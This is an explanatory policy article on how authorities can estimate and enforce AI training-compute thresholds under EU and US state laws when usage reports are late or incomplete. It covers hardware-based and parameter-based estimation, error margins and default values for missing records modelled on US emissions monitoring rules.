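# Enforcing AI training-compute thresholds when usage reports are late or incomplete

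## Compute thresholds and the records behind them

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such thresholds. A developer whose model exceeds one takes on duties that smaller developers don't have, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. Some researchers have proposed a stricter threshold, an amount of computation that no developer may exceed. To enforce either kind, a public authority has to find out how much computation a model has consumed, but it rarely sees that computation as it happens. It depends on usage reports, in which a developer, a compute provider (a company that rents out or operates the chips) or a device records how much computation took place in a period. These reports can arrive weeks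 late. Some cover only part of the machinery, and others contain estimates instead of measurements.

The argument for counting computation is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observe that more training compute tends to go with greater capability, that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and that outsiders such as compute providers can check it without learning proprietary details. They also concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since a threshold can catch models that pose little danger and miss some that may pose a lot, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability. They therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, largely agree and add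 that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

### Operations, speeds and totals

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

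That example assumes a chip running at peak speed. In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so a realistic calculation multiplies peak speed by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Cumulative training compute is the total computation that a rule counts towards one model across every stage of its training. Which computation should count is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because research linking computation to capability is based on that stage and because developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are from 2024, and the share could change. Legislators in all three states included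 the later stages, so a model can finish its main run below a threshold and cross it afterwards. A run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 if later stages added 14%.

A fictional developer will serve as the running case. It trains one model on 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation:

- 50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP/s
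- 1.98 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day
- 10^26 FLOP after about 58 days

It passes 10^25 FLOP before the end of its sixth day.

### Triggers and ceilings

A trigger threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply, though training may continue. A training ceiling is an amount that a developer may not exceed. A late report has very different consequences under each.

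Suppose the developer passes 10^26 FLOP on day 58 and the authority learns of it on day 68. If the threshold is a trigger, the authority demands the filings the developer owes, and the developer makes them ten days late. The delay may do harm, since a risk assessment that arrives after a model's release can't protect anyone before then, but the developer can still perform the duty. If the threshold is a ceiling, the developer uses another 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in those ten days, more than the EU's threshold. The authority can stop the run and perhaps compel the developer to delete the model, but it can't undo the computation. The developer keeps what it learned from the training, and the authority has to trust that no copy of the model survives.

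Overestimates also do more harm under a ceiling than under a trigger threshold. If the authority's figure is too high, a trigger threshold subjects a developer to assessments it did not owe, but the authority can later lift that requirement. Heim and Koessler ask for this option where precautionary measures depend on a compute figure. A ceiling enforced on the same mistaken figure halts a lawful run and leaves 50,000 chips idle.

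### The lines now in law

The EU's threshold is the lowest. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission by a fixed deadline, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider above the threshold can still avoid the systemic-risk classification if it shows from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk.

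The threshold may change. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend it, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and the rules to become enforceable that August.

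California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevents a developer from lowering its count by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

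A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it has begun training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. Because intention counts, an authority can in principle establish coverage from a training plan on the first day, long before any usage report shows that the threshold has been crossed. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

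California does not require developers that exceed the compute threshold to report how much compute they used. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but the required contents cover only a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions on use, plus risk assessments for large developers. Legislators seem to have recognized the difficulty, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, considering whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

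New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's definition almost word for word, including the passage on intention. Governor Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an extensive amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum civil penalties for developers by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

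One New York provision comes close to regulating training itself. In the Assembly's print of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer can cure a breach by filing, and the specific sanction is $1,000 for each day without a statement, on top of any penalty the attorney general wins in court. The statement covers the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. It need not include a compute figure, though the office that administers the act may prescribe further information and could ask for one.

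Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The enrolled text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) sets the same 10^26 threshold and counts the same stages of training. It requires disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, with the same daily penalty, and safety frameworks from January 1, 2028. Its definition of a frontier developer omits the wording about intention, so it is harder to tell whether a company halfway through a training run already qualifies.

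Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with their framework and publication duties. The requirement applies only once a developer qualifies as large, so an auditor is unlikely to examine a company that has wrongly placed itself below 10^26.

The United States had a federal reporting threshold for fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned training above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 through Executive Order 14148. A new federal threshold is under discussion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former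 AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 to a proposed cutoff at 10^25 FLOP. He put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

### Ceilings on paper, limits on capacity

All of these thresholds are triggers, not caps on the computation that may go into a model. There are international proposals for caps, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, places them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

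According to Ansari, the "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues combines a registry of chips, licences that work offline, and a tamper-proof hardware cap that halts execution once the count reaches a preset number of FLOP. A working cap would remove most of the problem of late reports, because the chip would stop whether or not anyone had read a report. But Ansari classes on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop it and a further four years to deploy it widely enough. Until then, an authority enforcing a ceiling would depend on the same reports as one enforcing a trigger.

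A US export rule of November 2026 sets what looks more like a hard limit, but on computing capacity. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16 bits scores about 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure.

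A cluster of that size stays within the limit however long it runs, but at 40% utilisation it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 385 days and 10^26 in ten and a half years. The revoked executive order had the opposite gap. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. The 50,000 chips in the running example have a combined peak of only 4.9 × 10^19, so they would have stayed below that threshold while the model they were training crossed 10^26 in two months. A limit on computing speed can therefore replace a limit on total compute only if someone also records how long the cluster runs.

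### Who holds the records

The relevant records lie with several parties, each of which collects them for its own purposes.

| Holder | What it can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chip-hours by workload, training logs, model and data sizes | Whether the log is complete and the labels are honest |
| Compute provider | Chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw, bandwidth | Work on the customer's own machines or with other providers |
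| Chip owner | Numbers and locations of chips, readings from counters on the chips | Which model the operations served |
| Electricity supplier | Metered consumption of a site | Whether the power went to AI training or to other computing |

Developers are best placed to know their total training compute and have the most reason to understate it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses, in chip-hours per workload. They consider this basic version too weak against companies that want to cheat, and argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. This is their own estimate, and the scheme is still a proposal. A 6% error on 10^26 FLOP would equal three and a half days of training in the running example.

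Providers' billing data is the most readily available check, and Ansari rates it as usable today. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations and memory traffic, which offer another check. Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Electricity meters are harder to evade but much less precise, because climate simulation draws power in the same way as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

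Governments have begun to collect some of the owners' records. Under the November export rule, exporters can ship chips without a licence to US-headquartered buyers in five countries if they report the shipments monthly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Governments can tell from such records how many chips a company could have used, but not what it ran on them.

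Late, partial and unreliable records distort the compute estimate in the running example in different ways. Suppose the authority relies on a provider's monthly statements. On day 58, the latest statement covers only the first 30 days, so its data age, the time since the last moment it covers, is 28 days. It supports a total of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the true figure. If 10,000 of the 50,000 chips are in the developer's own building, where no provider bills for them, the statement supports only 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

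Both figures also assume 40% utilisation, which is unverified. Utilisation cannot be calculated from chip-hours alone, and the developer usually supplies it. At 45% the model would have passed 10^26 FLOP on day 52, and at 35% on day 67. Ansari's review of the EU, US and British arrangements found that all of them rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

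## Estimating compute from usage records

Before adding up the computation in a usage report, an authority has to decide which entries belong to the model. Developers use the same chips to train a model, test unfinished versions, generate data and run failed experiments. The AI Act gives little guidance on which of these uses to count. Article 51 refers only to the cumulative computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model.

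### What goes into the total

The detailed EU rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

As a general rule, a developer should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That includes every operation that goes directly into updating the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It also includes the generation of synthetic data that the public can't access, even the samples that the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. The Commission lists several things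 that a developer may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), because they only diagnose
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help the model only through what the staff learned
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, and of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score the main model's answers
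- recomputed activations, the intermediate results that a developer discards to save memory and calculates again later

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating synthetic data that other developers could reuse meets neither condition, so they would exclude the compute used for it.

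The choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Running a model over one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on that token takes about 6. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which costs 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains on that:

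- training on 1 trillion synthetic tokens: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- generating 10 trillion tokens: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the JRC proposal, the total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, it is 1.12 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, it could apparently subtract the 4 × 10^24, bringing the total back to 7.2 × 10^24.

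Erben and colleagues have practical reasons for excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Such data remains useful outside the training run, as a collection of human writing does, and an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. An authority also can't infer the compute used from the size of the finished dataset, because one developer may keep one response in ten and another one in a hundred. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, was built using 17 models, many with undisclosed compute use.

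The study concedes that Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, and the Commission's reading fits the Act's wording better. But that reading is harder to enforce, because the developer may have generated the data months before the main run, on other chips, or through a commercial service whose hardware it never sees. A log of the training cluster would not record that compute.

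Both rules count data that a model generates for itself as it learns, and the amounts can be very large. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on that move. An authority that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

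### Where a total starts and ends

It is easy to decide which compute to count when a developer trains a model in one long run and then adjusts it briefly, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they cite an estimate of about 20% for the later stages, and they admit that they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

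Large reinforcement-learning stages make usage records harder to interpret. The chips alternate between generating answers, which a scoring system grades, and using the grades to update the model's parameters. A compute provider that sorts its customers' work into "training" and "inference" (the ordinary running of a finished model) may record much of this stage as inference, although that compute belongs in the training total.

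A developer can also repeat such stages on the same model indefinitely. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of starting a new run. Computation then builds up over a long period with no obvious start or end date.

The European Commission's rule on reused parameters at least sets a starting point for the estimate. When a developer merges several models, or uses an old model's parameters to initialise a new one, the computation used to produce those parameters counts toward the new model's total. Renaming a model therefore doesn't reset the count. If the fictional developer from the previous section stopped training its first model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and built a successor on it, the successor would pass 10^26 FLOP within six days of further training.

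Erben and colleagues are more lenient in one such case, where a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, a design that sends each input through only a few specialised parts of the network. They would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining the models may add little capability. The Commission's wording points to the sum, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could exploit their rule by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one, and would reconsider it if that happened.

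When to stop counting training compute is less settled. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act covers activities before deployment, which gives a clear endpoint only if the model is deployed once. A developer that updates a released model every few weeks deploys it again each time. The safest approach is probably to keep a running total for each model and the later versions trained from it, and to record that total at every release.

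Another company may carry out the later training. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which by itself exceeds the EU threshold. To apply the test, the authority needs compute figures from both companies, and any error in the original developer's total shifts the cutoff for the company modifying the model.

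### Counting by chips and hours

Once the authority knows what to count, it can estimate the amount in two ways. The European Commission describes both and lets developers use either, or any other method of sufficient accuracy. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, according to its developer's published description. The Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

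370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.50 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines print the result as 6.5 × 10^23. The chip-hours come from a record, but the 50% does not.

If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. Suppose the fictional developer uses its 50,000 chips for 30 days and then continues with 40,000. By day 58 it has used about 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it had reported only the initial number of chips, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

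A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and is typically about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an authority that applied the 16-bit peak to an 8-bit run would record half the true total. At 8 bits and the same 40% utilisation, the fictional developer would pass 10^26 FLOP after 29 days instead of 58. When a chip handled several formats at once and the log doesn't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which is more likely to overstate use than to understate it. The same choice would make sense for a log that omits the format.

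The hardware method captures all the work the chips did, however unusual the training technique. This is also a drawback under the EU rules, which exclude some of that work from the total. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware records can't separate techniques that share a chip, and they advise regulators against excluding particular techniques, but the Commission excluded several. A developer that evaluated its model on the training cluster may deduct that time, but it needs a log that labels each workload, and the authority has to believe the labels are accurate.

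### Counting by parameters and tokens

The second method ignores the chips and works from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, training involves a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the developer's software calculates how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and the backward pass about 4, so the total is roughly

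C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The European Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D is the number of tokens the model processed, counting repeats, which may be far larger than the number in the dataset. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the model processed about 10 trillion. An estimate based only on the dataset's size would have understated the computation by a factor of 164.

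For a mixture-of-experts model, P includes only the parameters used to process each token, so an authority that used the model's full size would overestimate compute. If a developer freezes part of a model while training the rest, Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter instead of 6.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens at 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues compared this with a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Longer texts take more compute per token because the model has to relate each token to the ones before it, and the simple formula leaves this work out. The two results differ by only about 6% because Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000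 tokens.

The gap would widen if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues recommend the detailed calculation in that case. The European Commission instead requires that the model's parameters greatly outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in its input. As printed, this condition excludes almost nothing, since a model with a billion parameters would satisfy it even with inputs of a hundred million tokens.

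Recomputing activations can make the two methods disagree even when every record is accurate. A developer that repeats a whole forward pass to save memory performs about 8 FLOP per parameter and token, but the EU rule counts only 6 of them. A counter on the chip would therefore show a third more FLOP than the legal total. An authority that uses such counters has to know whether the developer recomputed activations.

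Some developers are experimenting with models that replace most multiplications with one-bit arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models, but this adjustment deserves scepticism because they derived it from energy consumption. A chip that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy hasn't necessarily performed a thirty-eighth of the operations, so a developer could use the lower factor to reduce its reported total far more than the operation count justifies.

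### How closely the two methods agree

With both sets of records, an authority can check one estimate against the other. Erben and colleagues did this for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of 2 is within the normal range. They also cite Sevilla and colleagues, who earlier found differences of up to a factor of 2 when they had to guess some of the inputs. Because the developers volunteered the information about the 23 models, the comparison measures honest error, and an authority can learn little from it about how inaccurate a dishonest report might be.

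Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the authority use their geometric mean, the square root of the product. For estimates of a and 1.4a:

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would give 1.17a. The difference between the two means hardly matters here, but it grows as the estimates move further apart. If one estimate is ten times the other, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times.

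According to the study, using the geometric mean cuts the difference from 40% to about 20%. The 20% is the distance between the mean and each estimate, not between the mean and the true figure. The mean is 18% too high if the lower estimate is correct and 15% too low if the higher one is. If the developer omitted the same stage of training from both estimates, the mean omits it too. The study also calls the mean "more conservative", but the conservative estimate, in the sense used here, is the higher of the two.

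Hardware estimates can exceed parameter estimates for innocent reasons, since evaluations and restarts take up chip time without adding training tokens. The effect of restarts is small; failures every three hours reduced Meta's utilisation on Llama 3 by an estimated 1%. A parameter estimate well above the hardware estimate is more worrying. Suppose the fictional developer reports a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, or 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, while its provider's statements support only 9.9 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. Either utilisation was about 58%, or the developer also used chips that the provider never billed.

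Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if it is implausibly large, which they define as more than a factor of ten. That limit is far too generous given their own data. For example, a developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could report the hardware estimate truthfully but understate the parameter estimate by 90%, giving 3.1 × 10^24. The two figures would differ by a factor of 9.7, just inside the limit, so the gap would not count as evidence of non-compliance. Their geometric mean would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, so the developer would also avoid the duties that apply above it.

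The study argues that honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, so an authority can't infer fraud from a moderate gap. But an authority doesn't need proof of fraud to ask for an explanation, and the study elsewhere recommends a closer look at any significant divergence. A factor of ten might justify a formal finding, but an inquiry should start at a much smaller gap. As the study acknowledges, this kind of comparison won't catch a developer that falsifies both sets of records consistently.

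The authority may also have to ask for the second estimate, since the Commission lets developers choose one method. It has the power to do so in the EU, where providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and training time, whether or not the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and supply the documentation on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

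Developers are likely to resist disclosing parameter and token counts more than chip-hours, because they regard model design and dataset size as trade secrets. This is one reason Erben and colleagues favour hardware records as the main basis for regulation. They would also accept averages for a whole cluster, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a separate log for every chip would be unmanageable.

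### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The developer must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. For a reported total R, the true total C can then lie anywhere in the range

0.7 × R ≤ C ≤ 1.3 × R

Because the 30% margin is a share of the reported figure rather than the true one, the range of inconclusive reports extends further above the 10^25 FLOP threshold than below it. A report of 10^25 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, could correspond to a true total of 10^25. Only a report above 10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, guarantees that the model is over the threshold.

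| Reported total (FLOP) | Possible true total (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.69 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes |

If a US state applied the same margin to its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the fictional developer's reports would enter the uncertain range on day 45 and leave it on day 84. For those 39 days, the authority could not tell from the reports alone whether the model had crossed the threshold.

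On a plain reading, the margin allows for imprecise estimates but does not change the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 has made an acceptable estimate, but its model still exceeds the threshold. However, a developer whose model took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could choose to report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold and still within the 30% margin. The requirement to use best judgement is meant to prevent this, but the authority can check compliance only by reading the documented assumptions.

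The margin also supplies a better test for comparing two estimates than the factor of ten. If both are within 30%, the true total is at most 1.3 times the lower estimate and at least 0.7 times the higher. The two can therefore differ by at most

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

If the gap is larger, at least one of the estimates falls outside the margin, and the authority can ask the developer to identify which. Some honest developers would have to explain such gaps, since a factor of 2 is within the normal range, but an explanation takes much less work than an assessment of the whole model.

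### Missing utilisation logs

The margin assumes that the developer has reasonable records. Often the missing one is utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so an authority that knows only the chips and the hours faces a threefold uncertainty. After 58 days, the records of the fictional developer's 50,000 chips would support any of the following:

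| Utilisation | Total on day 58 (FLOP) | Day on which the model passes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 117 |
| 40% | 9.9 × 10^25 | 59 |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 39 |

No single assumed utilisation covers this range within a 30% margin. An estimate that assumes 40% is acceptable only if the true utilisation was between 28% and 52%. The European Commission assumed 50% in its examples, which covers 35% to 65%. If the true figure were 20%, that assumption would produce an estimate 2.5 times the actual compute. A rule can prescribe a default value for missing records, but somebody has to decide whether it should err high or low.

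Better records of the other quantities do little to help. Suppose the number of chips is uncertain by 2%, the hours by 3% and the utilisation by 25%. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 3² + 25²) ≈ 25.3%

Perfect counts of chips and hours would reduce the error in the compute estimate only to 25%. An authority with limited staff should therefore ask for utilisation logs before sending anyone to count chips.

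### Errors that do not average out

Collecting more reports reduces some errors and leaves others untouched. Suppose a developer measures utilisation every day, and each reading is off by about 10% in a random direction. Over 58 days the high and low readings largely cancel. The relative error of the total falls with the square root of the number of readings:

10% / √58 ≈ 1.3%

If the instrument reads 10% low every day, the total is also 10% low, however many readings there are. For a total of 10^26 FLOP, this constant error is 10^25 FLOP, or nearly six days of training in the running example, while the random errors amount to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or less than a day.

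Many real errors are partly shared across days. A wrong assumption about utilisation or number format affects every day in the same way, and so does an unreported building full of chips. If the correlation between any two days' errors is 0.5, the error of the 58-day total is about 7%, much closer to the constant case than to the random one. Errors also won't cancel across companies if an authority monitors many developers that all use the same wrong assumption.

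Omissions are especially troublesome because they always lower the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks about them. They chose 20% because it is close to the measurement error they expect anyway. But if the fictional developer left out a fifth of its computation, its reported total would reach 10^26 FLOP on day 73, two weeks after the actual total did. Further reports from the same log would repeat the omission. To correct it, the authority needs a separate measurement of what the log leaves out. If that measurement shows that a fifth is missing, the authority can divide the reported total by 0.8.

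## Filling gaps in the record with default values

When days are missing from a usage log, the authority still has to enter a figure for them, because leaving them out counts them as zero, which is too low if the chips were running. Regulators in several fields prescribe a default value instead. They tend to set it above the likely true figure, so that a company has little to gain from losing its records. Defaults suit records that no longer exist or never did. A report that is only late needs a different correction, because the real figure will arrive.

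### Missing sulphur dioxide readings

The US Acid Rain Program makes power plants measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously and hold a tradeable allowance for every ton. When a monitor fails, the operator must fill in each missing hour of data under a federal regulation, 40 CFR 75.33 (eCFR, *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*). The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, the percentage of the plant's operating hours in which it produced valid readings.

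| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 recorded hours, or the average of the neighbouring hours if that is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 95th percentile of the last 720 recorded hours, or the average of the neighbouring hours if that is higher |
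| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 recorded hours | Same |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential value | Same |

Suppose a monitor read 400 parts per million just before a gap and 440 just after it. Over the previous 720 hours of operation (30 days), 90% of its readings were at or below 500 (the 90th percentile), its 95th percentile was 540 and its highest reading was 610. The plant's maximum potential value is 900. For a two-day gap, the operator enters 500 at 97% availability, 540 at 92%, 610 at 85% and 900 at 75%. For a six-hour gap, the operator enters 420, the average of the readings before and after the gap, at either 97% or 92%, but 610 once availability drops below 90%.

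The maximum potential value is independent of the monitor's readings. For natural gas, for example, the operator can calculate it from the fuel's highest sulphur content and lowest heating value, or from figures that the regulation prescribes for both.

A companion section, eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, explains how to calculate availability. Once a plant has run for 8,760 hours (the length of a year), the operator calculates availability over the last 8,760 operating hours, leaving out time when the plant was idle. A monitor with a perfect record can therefore be out for 438 hours, or 18 days, before its availability falls below 95%, and for 73 days before it falls below 80%. The operator recalculates availability for every hour of a gap, so the substitute value can rise while the monitor is still broken.

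New monitors have no history to draw on. Until a monitor has recorded 720 valid hours, eCFR's *Initial missing data procedures* requires the operator to fill any gap, however long, with the average of the neighbouring hours. If the monitor has never produced a valid reading, the operator enters the maximum potential value.

The regulation also lets operators match the substitute value to what the plant was doing. An operator that burns several fuels may fill a gap using only hours when the plant burned the same fuel. For nitrogen oxides and exhaust gas flow, the regulation generally uses hours when the plant was running at a similar load. An authority could do the same for training compute by filling a gap in a reinforcement-learning stage with data from other days in that stage, because utilisation may have been quite different in the main run.

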